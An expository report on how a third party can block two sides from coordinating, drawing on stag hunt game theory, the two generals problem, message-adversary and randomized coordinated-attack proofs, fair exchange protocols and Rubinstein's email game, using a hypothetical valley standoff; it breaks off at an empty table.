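# Third Parties Who Disrupt Communication to Stop Two Sides from Coordinating

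## Two sides, a channel and a third party who wants them to fail

Two parties who would both gain by acting together usually have to arrange it through messages. A third party who would lose from their cooperation can try to prevent it by interfering with the messages or by making one party suspect the other. The problem arises in ceasefire talks, where an armed group may prefer the war to go on, and in computer networks, where an intruder may have access to the connection between two machines. Game theorists, computer scientists and researchers on peace processes have each studied parts of the problem.

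In this report, a disruptor is a third party that gains if two sides fail to coordinate and acts to make them fail. A channel is any means the two sides use to exchange messages, such as radio, a computer network, a courier or a mediator.

In a hypothetical standoff, two forces, North and South, are dug in on opposite sides of a valley. Each would send its soldiers home if it trusted the other to do the same on the same morning. A third group in the hills wants the valley for itself and hopes the standoff lasts.

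### The stand-down game

Each force chooses whether to stand down or stay armed, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same.

| | The other side stands down | The other side stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| Stand down | 4 | 0 |
| Stay armed | 2 | 2 |

A side that stays armed gets 2 whatever the other does. A side that stands down gets 4 if the other does too, but 0 if it stands down alone, because it is then at the other's mercy. Neither side gains by tricking the other into disarming, since that yields 2 instead of 4. This separates the stand-down game from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by betraying a cooperative partner. The stand-down game has two stable outcomes, both sides standing down or both staying armed, because neither side can then do better by changing its choice alone.

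Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Let p be North's estimate of the probability that South will stand down. If North stands down, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 4p. If it stays armed, it gets 2 for certain. Standing down is worthwhile only if 4p is at least 2, so p must be at least 1/2.

Brian Skyrms (2001) uses nearly the same numbers in *The Stag Hunt*. Two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hunter who settles for hare gets 3 whatever the other does. The same calculation now gives a threshold of 3/4, so a hunter will go for the stag only if he thinks there is at least a 3/4 chance that his partner will too. If he thinks his partner is equally likely to do either, he will take the hare. Rational players can still reach the stag, Skyrms writes, but "they need a measure of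 trust to do so". In games of this form, the threshold is the safe payoff divided by the shared one, so a more bearable standoff raises the trust needed for a stand-down and leaves a disruptor with less to do.

The disruptor therefore only has to push one side's p below 1/2. It doesn't have to make North and South enemies or change what either of them wants.

Suspicion on one side is enough to keep both sides armed in a model of conflict between states by the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*. Each side is either normal, preferring peace if the other is peaceful, or bad, always acting with hostility. Neither can see which the other is. (The stand-down game is a special case of their model. Subtracting 2 from every payoff and halving the result gives the numbers in their table.) Suppose North thinks South is more likely than not to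 be bad. Then North's p is below 1/2 even if every normal South would stand down, so North stays armed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that each side knows how much the other mistrusts it, so even a normal South can work out what North will do, and stays armed as well. Both get 2 instead of the 4 they wanted, although only North was suspicious.

The strength of the evidence the disruptor needs depends on North's initial belief. If North starts with a probability of p = 9/10 that South means to stand down, the odds are nine to one. To bring them below even, the disruptor must show North something more than nine times as likely to come from a South that means to stay armed as from one that means to stand down. A stray shot at night probably falls short of that, but a written order bearing the southern commander's signature might be enough.

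### What a disruptor can do

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out the usual assumption in internet standards that an attacker has nearly complete control of the channel. The attacker can read any message and can remove, change or inject messages without anyone noticing. When people carry the messages, a disruptor can also target the messenger. A disruptor may also leave the channel alone altogether. The group in the hills has all of these choices.

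| Method | Example | What the two sides notice |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy messages | The group jams the radio in the hour before dawn, when North expects South's final word. | Silence |
| Delay messages | It holds South's courier at a roadblock until noon, and his yes to a dawn stand-down comes six hours late. | An answer too late to use |
| Read messages | It listens in, learns the withdrawal route and lays an ambush there. | Nothing, until the ambush |
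| Alter messages | It changes "six o'clock" to "eight o'clock" in North's proposal, so that North would stand down two hours before South. | An ordinary message |
| Forge messages | It sends South a note in the northern commander's name that calls off the deal. | An ordinary message with bad news |
| Attack the messenger | It shoots at the mediator's car, and the mediator stops crossing the valley. | The loss of the one person both sides spoke to |
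| Stage an event | It fires mortar rounds at South from a ridge beside North's lines. | What looks like a breach by North |

Three terms recur in the literature. Jamming is blocking a channel with interference. Interception is reading or capturing a message on its way, whether or not it still arrives. Forgery is sending a message that falsely appears to come from one of the two sides.

Few disruptors can do everything in the table. Rescorla and Korver separate passive attacks, in which the attacker only reads messages, from active ones, in which it also sends something over the line, and they point out that an attacker who can forge a message cannot necessarily see the reply. A forger who cannot see replies can announce in South's name that the deal is off, but cannot answer when North sends a question back to South. The most dangerous attacker is what engineers call the man in the middle,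 who poses as South to North and as North to South, so that each side believes it has a private line to the other. Sending a question back doesn't help in this case, because the attacker receives it and replies. Rescorla and Korver note that many techniques for protecting the stream of messages also fail here, because the attacker has faked the identity of the party at the other end.

A disruptor can also do harm with a genuine message. Suppose the group in the hills recorded North's order to man the trenches during an alert last month and plays it to North's outposts on the night of the stand-down. The voice and the codeword are both correct. Rescorla and Korver call this a replay attack and note that the attacker does not even have to understand the recording.

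The staged event instead makes one side misread what the other has done. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call imperfect observation of an adversary's actions misperception. In their example from ancient Greece, a junior Athenian commander or an ally of Athens might act more aggressively than the leaders in Athens wished, and Sparta might read the act as Athenian policy. Any side that watches another from a distance can make this error, and a disruptor can stage an act to cause it. Codes and secure lines don't prevent it. North can use the intact channel to deny that it fired the mortars, but it would send the same denial if it were guilty.

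If North does not know that the rounds fell, it will not even send a message to explain them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use a separate term, misunderstanding, for uncertainty about what the other side has seen or how far it now trusts you. A provocation that only one side sees creates this uncertainty. South draws its conclusions about North, while North keeps preparing for dawn, unaware that it has anything to explain.

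### Knowing that the other side knows

Telling the other side something is less simple than it sounds, even when no one is disrupting communication. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone in a group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on without end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives a classroom example. Each student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. This is mutual knowledge, the first step toward common knowledge. Then one student mentions aloud that the instructor has told him he will be late. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but every student now knows that the others know, and that they know she knows. The fact is now common knowledge, and the class could act on it together, say by agreeing to go for coffee.

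North and South cannot speak face to face, so they send messages across the valley over a channel that may fail. Each message that arrives adds only one step to what they know about each other's knowledge. Suppose North sends the message "We stand down at dawn" and it arrives. South now knows the plan, but North does not know that South knows. South can send a confirmation, a message saying that an earlier message arrived or that an agreement stands. If the confirmation arrives, North knows that South knows, but South does not know whether the confirmation arrived.

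South cannot tell whether its confirmation reached North, because it hears nothing more in either case. This matters because North may well stay armed if it has heard no answer. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) tells the same story about two generals who must attack together or lose. If North sent a third message to say that the confirmation came, South would be sure, but North would not know whether that message had arrived. Computer scientists have proved that no number of such messages makes joint action certain.

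In the stand-down game, however, p only has to be at least 1/2, so the two sides don't need certainty. To see how much a single confirmation helps, suppose that the channel loses one message in ten at random. North will announce the hour and South will confirm. They also agree on a default rule that each will stay armed if no message arrives.

In 81 cases out of 100, both messages get through and both sides stand down. In 10 cases the announcement fails and both sides stay armed, so they lose the deal but nobody is put in danger. In the other 9, the announcement arrives but the confirmation fails, so South stands down alone.

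South should stand down once the announcement reaches it. It puts the chance that its confirmation will arrive at 9/10, so standing down is worth 3.6 on average, against a safe 2 for staying armed. If North hears nothing back, it should stay armed, as the default rule says. Out of every 100 cases, North's announcement fails in 10 and South's confirmation fails in 9, so after a silent night the chance that South is standing down is 9 in 19, a little under 1/2. Both sides are doing the best they can, and South carries the remaining risk because it sent the last message. If South insisted on a further reply from North before standing down, the risk would pass to North.

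### Accident, interference and bad faith

The calculations above assumed accidental loss, which is unintended message loss from causes such as noise or equipment failure. Deliberate loss is message loss caused by a disruptor who chooses which messages fail. Accidental loss affects the announcement and the confirmation alike, and would leave South exposed by standing down alone on 9 mornings in 100. A disruptor who knows the rule will let every announcement through and destroy every confirmation, so South will stand down alone every time, even though the disruptor stops only one message a night.

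A count of lost messages is thus a poor measure of the danger, because South also has to consider who might be choosing which ones are lost. Suppose that, after the announcement arrives, South believes with probability d that such a disruptor is at work. It then puts the chance that its confirmation gets through at 9/10 × (1 − d), which is below 1/2 when d is more than 4/9. In that case South will refuse to stand down even on a night when the line is clear and the group in the hills is asleep, so suspicion of interference can prevent coordination without any actual interference.

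Deliberate and accidental losses are hard to tell apart in practice. The word jamming usually implies intent, and one definition in *jamming*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards agency NIST, is "a deliberate communications disruption". But MITRE's *Jamming*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, also covers accidental jamming, with much the same effect on the signal. According to MITRE, deliberate jammers are hard to identify because the source can be small and highly mobile, and because people can jam their own side's communications by tuning to the wrong frequency or pointing at the wrong satellite. Reception returns once the jammer stops, but that doesn't recover the lost time or put a delayed schedule back on track.

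If North has heard nothing, the cause may be an accident or interference, but South may also have chosen not to answer, so it matters who the saboteur is. Peace researchers use the word spoiler for a leader or group that sees a peace as a threat and acts to undermine it, and *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* limits the term to those who use violence. Under that definition, a spoiler can be inside or outside the talks. An outside spoiler is a disruptor whose target is a peace. A party that sabotages its own talks is a spoiler but not a disruptor, because it is not a third party and was never playing the stand-down game. It has the payoffs of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's bad type, which does better by being hostile whatever the other side does. Better information about such a party ought to lower p, since the suspicion is correct.

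A southern officer who opposes the deal and opens fire against orders is a disruptor, even though he wears South's uniform, because South's leaders still want the 4. Rescorla and Korver make a similar distinction for computers. The usual assumption is that the machines at both ends are sound and an attacker controls the line between them. They call protection against an attack "extraordinarily difficult" once one of the machines has been compromised.

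When no answer arrives, North can't easily tell why. If South is acting in bad faith, it can choose not to answer and blame the jamming. But the group in the hills can also destroy South's answer and leave South to be blamed for the silence, or the weather can stop the message. North has a reason to give up on South only if South chose not to answer. Otherwise, North does better to try again by another route.

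## What proofs say when messages can be destroyed

Computer scientists who study unreliable channels work out what two sides can still guarantee each other when messages may not arrive, mostly without specifying why a message fails. In nearly all of their proofs, a message arrives exactly as its sender wrote it or not at all, so the proofs don't cover forged notes or staged mortar fire.

### The last message cannot matter

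The oldest of these results concerns the coordinated attack problem. *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (Godard and Perdereau, 2021) traces the problem to a 1975 paper by Akkoyunlu and two co-authors, who told it as a story about gangsters plotting a big job. Jim Gray named it the "Two Generals Paradox" in 1978, while modelling how separate databases agree to record the same transaction.

Two generals are camped on either side of a valley held by the enemy, and they must attack together or lose. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will, but their messenger may get lost in the dark or be captured. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a version in which the generals cannot attack even though every messenger happens to get through.

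North and South are in the same position if each refuses to stand down unless it is certain the other will too, though the stand-down game requires only a probability of 1/2. Suppose they adopt a procedure, a fixed set of rules about what to send and when to stand down. If the procedure ensures that neither side stands down alone, and that neither stands down when no message arrives, then neither side ever stands down. The proof works by counting the messages that have arrived by dawn.

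The rules forbid either side to stand down if no messages arrive. Suppose that k arrivals are never enough for the two sides to stand down, but that k + 1 are. One side, say South, sent the last of those messages. South hears nothing afterwards, so it cannot tell whether the message arrived and stands down either way. Since South never stands down alone, North must also stand down even if the last message is lost. Both sides would then stand down after only k arrivals, which contradicts the assumption. So k + 1 arrivals are not enough either, and by the same argument neither is any larger number.

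In a three-message exchange, North announces the hour, South confirms, and North acknowledges the confirmation. By the argument above, North's second message cannot matter, so the sides could drop it. South's confirmation is then the last message, so they could drop it for the same reason, and then the announcement. North would then stand down without having exchanged any messages with South, which the rules forbid.

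Fagin and colleagues credit the induction to Yemini and Cohen, who published it in 1979. The induction uses only the fact that the last message could have failed to arrive, so it applies equally to a valley full of spies and to an empty one where the messenger might miss the path in the dark.

### What an unreliable channel cannot create

Halpern and Moses explain the failure in terms of common knowledge. They first prove that if a procedure never leaves one side acting alone, then whenever the two sides act under it, it is common knowledge that both are acting. For example, if North stands down under such a procedure, South also stands down in every situation that North cannot tell apart from the present one, so North knows that both are standing down. South knows it for the same reason. Because this is true whenever the two sides act, each also knows that the other knows, and so on without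 end.

They then show that an unreliable channel cannot supply that knowledge. A channel is unreliable in their sense if, at any moment, it is possible that no further message will ever arrive, and if a side that hears nothing must allow that none of its own messages got through. Over such a channel, a fact can be common knowledge at a given hour only if it would have been common knowledge at that hour had no messages arrived. Nobody stands down when no messages arrive, so it never becomes common knowledge that both are standing down, and without that knowledge neither side ever does.

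The theorem still allows coordinated action without messages. Halpern and Moses note that if everyone can read the same clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Two sides that agree face to face on Sunday to stand down at dawn on Friday can do so even if a disruptor jams every frequency all week. But the jamming does stop them from changing the plan safely. If North decides on Wednesday to postpone, it must again rely on messages that may be destroyed.

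Unpredictable delays can prevent common knowledge just as the destruction of messages can. Halpern and Moses prove the same theorem for channels on which every message arrives but may take any length of time. If the delay has a known limit and the two sides share a clock, they can reach common knowledge. Suppose the courier never takes more than six hours and North writes "sent at six in the evening" on its letter. At midnight it is common knowledge that North sent it. Without the time on the letter, even a tiny uncertainty about when it arrives prevents common knowledge, because each further level of "North knows that South knows" takes another full delay to reach. A disruptor who holds couriers at a roadblock for unpredictable periods removes the known limit on delay, so dating the letter no longer works.

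Fagin and colleagues argue that the two sides cannot reach common knowledge even when it amounts to a finite number of levels, as it does when each side has only a finite number of possible states. The trouble therefore does not come from defining common knowledge as an infinite series.

Halpern and Moses concede that real generals probably don't need to attack at exactly the same time. But they prove that over an unreliable channel, no procedure can guarantee even that both sides will eventually attack if either one does. The two sides can still have a high probability of acting together if they can make suitable assumptions about how often messages fail, but a disruptor can make those assumptions false.

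### Five copies of one message

Suppose North sends "We stand down at dawn" five times and then stands down. South stands down if even one copy arrives. If each copy fails independently with probability 1/10, all five fail with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, so North would stand down alone on one night in 100,000. If a disruptor destroys all five copies every night, North stands down alone every night.

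The small number depends on copies being lost independently, and accidents can violate that too. If a storm brings down the radio mast on one night in a hundred, all the copies sent that night are lost, and the risk to North rises to about 1 in 100. Sending fifty copies would not lower that risk unless they travelled by routes that do not fail together.

Extra copies help little when North suspects a disruptor. Let d again be the probability, in North's view, that a disruptor is destroying every message. The chance that South will stand down is then just under 1 − d, and North should go ahead only if d is less than about 1/2. South's limit was 4/9 in the earlier arrangement with one announcement and one confirmation, so repetition raises the tolerable suspicion only slightly, and no number of copies can raise it above 1/2.

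### Seven kinds of enemy

A disruptor with unlimited power over the channel defeats any procedure, but few have that power. Computer scientists describe the limits on a disruptor with a message adversary, the set of all patterns of message loss that a procedure must withstand. Godard and Perdereau use the term to describe which messages arrive, regardless of the reason.

Godard and Perdereau imagine two generals, White and Black, who each send one messenger a day. The generals succeed if they reach the same decision, but if both wanted the same thing from the start, they must decide on that. Godard and Perdereau compare seven enemies.

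| What the enemy can do | Can the generals agree? |
|---|---|
| Capture nobody | Yes, in one day |
| Capture White's messengers only | Yes, in one day |
| Capture Black's messengers only | Yes, in one day |
| Capture the messengers of one general, who could be either, and after the first capture take all his later ones | Yes, in two days |
| Capture any messengers of one general, who could be either | Yes, in two days |
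| Capture at most one messenger a day, from either side | No |
| Capture any messenger | No |

If only White's messengers are at risk, Black's always arrive, and the generals can adopt Black's preference. If the enemy has a spy in one camp and the generals don't know which, they need a second day. On the first day, each general sends his preference. On the second, each reports whether he received the other's. If White hears nothing on the second day, the spy must be in Black's camp, so White's own messengers are safe and his first message arrived. If he does hear from Black, he learns from the report whether his first message arrived. By the second evening, each general knows which of the first day's messages got through. They follow White's preference if both arrived, and otherwise the one that did. The same method works against an enemy who learns a general's code from the first messenger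 it catches and then catches all the rest.

The generals agree in two days even if the spy stops every message one of them ever sends. If the enemy can instead capture one messenger a day from either side, at least one messenger still gets through each day, but the generals cannot be sure of agreeing even after a thousand days.

This is because when Black's messenger reaches White, White cannot tell whether his own messenger also got through that day. Each day has three possible outcomes (both arrive, only White's does, or only Black's does), so ten days have 59,049 possible patterns. Godard and Perdereau number the patterns in a line so that for any two neighbouring patterns, one of the generals cannot tell them apart. At one end of the line, White never hears from Black and must follow his own preference. Black must do the same at the other end, where he never hears from White. If their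 preferences differ, the decision must change between two neighbouring patterns somewhere along the line. One general cannot tell those two patterns apart and makes the same choice in both, so in one of them the generals decide differently.

Godard and Perdereau prove that if the enemy never captures both messengers on the same day, the generals can agree as long as they can rule out even one infinite pattern of deliveries and captures in which each keeps hearing from the other now and then. One such pattern has no captures. The generals can therefore agree if they know that the enemy will capture a messenger some day, although they cannot fix in advance how long agreement will take.

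The method that defeats the spy depends on the generals being right that only one camp has a spy. If both do, White will take Black's silence as proof that his own message arrived even when it did not. This is one of the strongest reasons in the proofs to ask what a disruptor cannot do before asking how many messages to send.

### Drawing a secret number

Two sides, North and South, can also use chance against an enemy who may stop any message. Varghese and Lynch (1992) proposed a procedure for doing so in *A Tradeoff Between Safety and Liveness for Randomized Coordinated Attack Protocols*.

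The two sides agree on a number of rounds, say ten, and each sends a message in every round. At the start, North draws a number from 1 to 10 at random and includes it in all its messages. Each side keeps a count that starts at 0. A side's count goes to 1 when it hears from the other, to 2 when it hears that the other's count has reached 1, and so on. If nothing fails, both counts reach 10. After the last round, a side stands down if it knows that both are willing and its count is at least as high as the secret number. Otherwise it stays armed.

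The two counts never differ by more than one. Suppose the disruptor lets every message through for six rounds, lets only South's message through in the seventh, and then destroys everything. North's count ends at 7 and South's at 6. Both sides stand down if the secret number is 6 or lower, and both stay armed if it is 8 or higher. North stands down alone only if the number is 7, which has a probability of 1/10. Whichever messages the disruptor destroys, at most one of the ten possible numbers makes the two sides act differently.

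*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) shows that the count measures how many levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" a side has reached towards common knowledge. Because the other number is random, the disruptor cannot know which level will matter.

With R rounds, this procedure produces a mismatch with a probability of at most 1/R, or 10% for 10 rounds and 1% for 100. Varghese and Lynch proved that under any procedure, some pattern of losses produces a mismatch with a probability of at least 1/(R + 1), or about 9.1% for 10 rounds and 0.99% for 100. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum have since raised this lower bound to 1/R, which this procedure meets exactly, for cases where both sides must stay armed if either is unwilling.

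Their proof repeats the induction with probabilities instead of certainties. When every message arrives and both sides are willing, both must stand down for certain. If North's final message is destroyed, North does not notice, so its chance of standing down stays at 1, and South's can be lower by at most the permitted risk of a mismatch. If every message from South whose arrival South cannot know about is then destroyed too, South's chance stays the same, and North's can fall below it by at most the same amount. Each step shortens the conversation by one round, and after R steps one side has heard nothing and must stay armed. The chance of standing down has then fallen from 1 to 0 in R steps, so the permitted risk must be at least 1/R.

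To bring the risk down to the 0.00001 that five copies achieved against accidental loss, North and South would need 100,000 rounds. Sending more messages reduces the risk quickly when losses are accidental, but very slowly when an enemy picks the worst pattern of losses. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also consider a channel on which at least one message arrives in every round, as with the enemy who captures at most one messenger a day. There the floor on the risk shrinks by a factor of three with each extra round, though they do not give a procedure that reaches it.

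The disruptor must not learn the secret number, since one who knows it can always time the cut to produce a mismatch. Almeida (2007) objects in the lecture slides *Distributed Consensus with Link Failures* that the model therefore understates what an attacker can do if they can read and remove messages in transit. North and South can meet much of this objection by encrypting the number. Both send a message in every round whatever the number is, so the pattern of traffic does not reveal it.

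### Waiting for a quieter hour

The secret-number procedure ends at a fixed time. Two sides without a deadline can instead wait to decide until the channel improves. *Randomization Can Be a Healer* (Moniz, Neves and colleagues, 2009) presents a procedure of this kind for wireless networks, where computers briefly lose contact because of interference, collisions or movement.

Each computer starts with a 0 or a 1 and keeps broadcasting its current value. It moves to the next phase when it has heard from a majority, or from a computer that is already further on. It decides when it sees a majority behind one value. If it finds no preferred value to adopt, it picks one by flipping a coin. No two computers ever decide differently, however many messages fail, but progress is guaranteed only in rounds with few enough failures. If k of n computers must decide, the limit is ⌈n/2⌉(n − k) + k − 2 failures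 per round, where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. With ten computers and six that must decide, that is 24 out of 100 transmissions.

For two parties who must both decide, the formula gives zero, so a disruptor who destroys one message in every round removes any guarantee that North and South will ever finish. How long the disruptor has the resources to keep doing this is a question for research on jamming.

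Safety here also means only that the procedure rules out contradictory decisions. One computer may still decide while the other is waiting. That is harmless if the undecided computer just records its entry a minute late. But if South decides to stand down while North is still undecided and remains at its guns, South gets the payoff of 0 it was trying to avoid. Waiting for quiet protects the two sides only when neither has to act before both have decided.

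*Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model* (Danezis, Komatovic and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the difficulty comes from hostile timing. It considers groups in which some members may lie, and in which every message eventually arrives but may take any length of time. The usual proofs assume that an enemy chooses the order of delivery. The paper replaces the enemy with a random scheduler, which repeatedly picks a sender and a receiver and delivers the oldest message waiting between them. This makes some tasks possible that are impossible against a hostile scheduler. With three members, one of whom may lie, the honest ones reach the same decision with a probability that approaches 1 as they add rounds.

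Part of their motivation was practical. They know of agreement systems that have run on ordinary wide-area networks for long periods without getting stuck, even without the random coin that theory calls for. This suggests that everyday networks don't behave like the worst case. It is of little help to two sides facing a disruptor, because the benefit depends on nobody choosing the order in which messages arrive.

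An early version of their model let an enemy win back some of that choice. The scheduler picked individual messages at random, so dishonest members could influence what arrived next by flooding the network with their own messages. Picking a pair of members instead of a message prevented this, because a sender with a thousand messages waiting is no more likely to be picked than a sender with one.

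### Exchanging signatures on a deal

Some agreements take effect when signed, before either side acts. North and South may want to exchange signatures so that either both end up holding the other's signature or neither does. Whoever signs first takes a risk, because the other side can keep the signed copy and use it to bargain elsewhere without being bound itself.

No fixed procedure between the two sides alone removes that risk, even over a perfect channel. Neither side has a document that a court would enforce at the beginning, and both do at the end. A message changes only what its receiver holds, so some message must give one side an enforceable document while the other still has none. The side that receives it can stop there. Agreeing to send at the same moment doesn't help, because one side can wait until it has read the other's message. Sending the signatures in small pieces narrows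 the gap, but one side will still be a piece ahead of the other.

A disruptor can cause the same result between two honest sides by cutting the line just after that message. The side left without a signature then has good reason to think the other has cheated.

The simplest remedy is a guarantor, a trusted outsider that relays, witnesses or enforces an agreement. Both sides give it their signatures, and it releases them when it has both. But the guarantor then has to handle every deal, even when nothing goes wrong. Cryptographers have devised "optimistic" protocols that involve the guarantor only in a dispute. These protocols rely on a promise that binds nobody until the guarantor converts it into a signature. A typical exchange has four messages.

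1. North sends South its promise.
2. South sends North its promise.
3. North sends its actual signature.
4. South sends its actual signature.

If all four messages arrive, the guarantor never hears about the deal. If South has North's promise but doesn't receive North's signature, South takes the promise to the guarantor, which converts it, and leaves its own signature there for North. If North has sent its signature and gets none back, it takes South's promise to the guarantor in the same way. If North has sent its promise and heard nothing, it can ask the guarantor to cancel. The guarantor acts on whichever request reaches it first and gives both sides the same answer from then on, so North cannot cancel the deal and still enforce South's promise.

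With this arrangement, a disruptor who cuts the line between North and South can delay the deal or cause its cancellation, but cannot leave one side bound and the other free. This protection requires an honest guarantor that both sides can eventually reach. If the disruptor can permanently cut South off from the guarantor, the original problem returns. Because contact may come only after dawn, the method can settle whether a text binds both sides but cannot make two armies move at the same hour.

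### How much certainty two sides need

Almeida also makes the opposite criticism of worst-case proofs, that they are too pessimistic about accidents. A procedure that must cope with every pattern of loss has to allow for nights when no message arrives. He suggests giving each message a probability of failure, or making an assumption that holds in a stated share of cases, such as no more than a few failures in a row 99% of the time. Either way, the two sides have to estimate how often the line fails by itself and how likely it is that somebody wants it to fail, and no theorem can give them those estimates.

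They may not need to estimate it very accurately. Suppose North and South use the secret-number procedure with ten rounds, and every message arrives unless a disruptor interferes. Without interference, both stand down and North gets 4. The worst a disruptor can do to North is let South's first message through and destroy all the others, which leaves North's count at 1 and South's at 0. North then stands down alone if the secret number is 1, and otherwise both stay armed. North's average payoff is 9/10 × 2, or 1.8, compared with the 2 it would get by staying armed from the start.

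If d is the probability of such a disruptor, North does at least as well on average by taking part as long as 4(1 − d) + 1.8d is at least 2, so d can be as high as 10/11. With five copies of an announcement, the limit was about 1/2. North can accept a 10% risk of a mismatch, which is far higher than 0.00001, even when it thinks a disruptor is probably at work.

The calculation assumes that North will follow the procedure. Suppose the secret number is 1, South's first message arrives, and then North hears nothing for nine rounds. The procedure requires North to stand down, although North now has strong reason to think that South will not. If North reconsiders, it will stay armed. If South expects this, it has less reason to stand down when its own count only just reaches the secret number, and the same doubt can then spread to higher counts. The proofs assume that both sides obey, but Ariel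 Rubinstein's electronic mail game, a model of two players who confirm each other's messages over an unreliable line, lets each player choose for itself.

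## Game models of an outsider who feeds mistrust

Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side gains by changing its plan alone. In their models, two sides can stay armed even when almost every message arrives, and an outsider can keep them armed without interfering with their messages.

### Confirmations that never settle the matter

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) adapted the coordinated attack problem to players who decide for themselves. In the valley version of his game, both sides do best by staying armed on an ordinary night and standing down on an open night. Only North learns which kind of night it is.

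| | Ordinary night | Open night |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay armed | 2 each | 0 each |
| Both stand down | 0 each | 2 each |
| One side stands down alone | −2 for that side, 0 for the other | −2 for that side, 0 for the other |

An open night is the stand-down game with 2 subtracted from every payoff, so p must still be at least 1/2. Rubinstein makes the penalty for standing down alone larger than the reward for success, which raises the threshold, but his result also holds when the two are equal.

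On an open night, North's computer automatically sends a message to South's. Each computer then confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until a message fails to arrive. Each message fails by accident with probability 1/10. Each side sees how many messages its own computer sent, and then chooses.

1. If North's count is 0, it is an ordinary night and North stays armed.
2. If South's count is 0, either it is an ordinary night or North's message failed. Suppose that 51 nights in 100 are ordinary, the figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Then the chance of an ordinary night is 51 in 55.9, or about 91%, and South stays armed.
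3. If North's count is 1, North sent a message and heard nothing. In 10 cases out of 100 the message failed, and in 9 it arrived but the confirmation failed. The chance that South's count is 0 is therefore 10/19, so South is probably armed and North stays armed too.
4. If South's count is 1, the same sum gives a chance of 10/19 that its confirmation failed. That would leave North at a count of 1, where North stays armed, so South does as well.

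The odds are the same at every later message count, so both sides stay armed however many messages arrive. A more reliable line doesn't help, because even if only one message in a thousand fails, so that the computers exchange a thousand messages on an average open night, the chance that a side's own last message was the one that failed is still slightly above 1/2. Rubinstein concludes that even a very long chain of "North knows that South knows" is very different from common knowledge.

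Both sides did stand down on 81 nights in 100 under the earlier arrangement of one announcement and one confirmation. South expected no reply to its confirmation, so it learned nothing from silence and could rely on a 9/10 chance of delivery. In Rubinstein's game a reply is always due, so silence always raises the chance that the last message was lost. Suppose the sides cap the exchange at three messages. By the argument above, both then stay armed unless the first two arrive. If they do, North stands down, because it expects no reply to the third message and can rely on a 9/10 chance of delivery. South stands down only if the third message arrives. Both therefore stand down on 73 open nights in 100, and North stands down alone on 8. With a cap of 100 messages, both stand down on about three open nights in 100,000. With a single announcement and no confirmation, both stand down on 90 nights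 in 100, although North then has a 1/10 risk of standing down alone.

Two sides who can choose whether to confirm may therefore do better by agreeing to stop early. The agreement is fragile, because South would like one more reply before it leaves its trenches. Once South expects that reply, it will be alarmed if none arrives, and the doubts return. There is also always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages and stay armed. *Faulty Communication*, an analysis of variations on the game, finds that the coordination failure persists with more realistic timing and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once, and that it may persist when players decide for themselves whether to communicate.

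Another reply is that few people reason this far. Suppose each commander follows the induction for only a few steps. He stays armed after two messages, but after twenty he regards the matter as settled and stands down. A long exchange then helps, but the commanders are at risk if they reason to different depths. If North reasons five steps and South fifteen, and the exchange ends at a count of ten, North stands down alone.

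### When somebody picks the message that fails

*A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* (Halpern, 2018) treats the environment that loses messages as running its own protocol, much like nature's strategy in game theory. Unlike a disruptor, nature has no stake in the outcome. Published variations on the electronic mail game generally keep the loss random, and the version in which an enemy chooses which message to destroy seems to remain open. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) summarises a related model by Edmond (2008), in which citizens can overthrow a dictator if they act together, and the dictator improves his chances by jamming their signals about how likely a revolution is to succeed.

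If the two sides play Rubinstein's game as he describes it, a disruptor is unnecessary because occasional accidents already keep them armed. If they limit the number of messages, the best attack depends on what the disruptor wants. A disruptor who only wants the standoff to last can destroy the first announcement, which prevents the deal without putting anyone in danger. One who wants to catch a side exposed will let every message through except the last. Because the earlier messages arrive whether or not such a disruptor is at work, the sides can learn nothing about the danger from even fifty successful confirmations.

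Varghese and Lynch's secret number keeps the disruptor from knowing which message matters. But doubts about whether the other side will obey the rule can spread from one message count to the next, as in Rubinstein's game. The sides can prevent this by committing to the rule before the exchange begins, for instance by letting a machine apply it.

### An attack as evidence about a partner

A disruptor who cannot reach the channel may still be able to change what one side believes about the other. *Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter, 2002) models this in a peace process where a government negotiates with moderate opposition leaders while extremists within the opposition want the talks to fail.

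The government doesn't know whether the moderates mean to keep the peace or how well they can control the extremists. The extremists decide whether to attack, and the moderates may try to stop them. The government sees whether an attack succeeds, then decides whether to go on with the deal. A successful attack may mean that the moderates couldn't stop it or that they didn't want to. The extremists gain from attacking when the government will conclude that the moderates didn't want to stop them.

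Suppose, for illustration, that North initially puts the probability that South is trustworthy at 0.7. Only a trustworthy South will stand down, so North's trust is the same as p. Suppose also that South is strong. An attack by the group in the hills then gets through with probability 0.2 if South is trustworthy and 0.6 if it is not, because an untrustworthy South makes little effort to stop it. The probability that South is trustworthy and an attack gets through is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability that South is untrustworthy and an attack gets through is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. After an attack, North's trust therefore falls to 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44, which is below the 1/2 it needs to stand down.

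If South is so weak that even a trustworthy South lets an attack through with probability 0.5, an attack lowers trust only to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.18) ≈ 0.66.

| | Trust before | Trust after an attack | Trust if no attack gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
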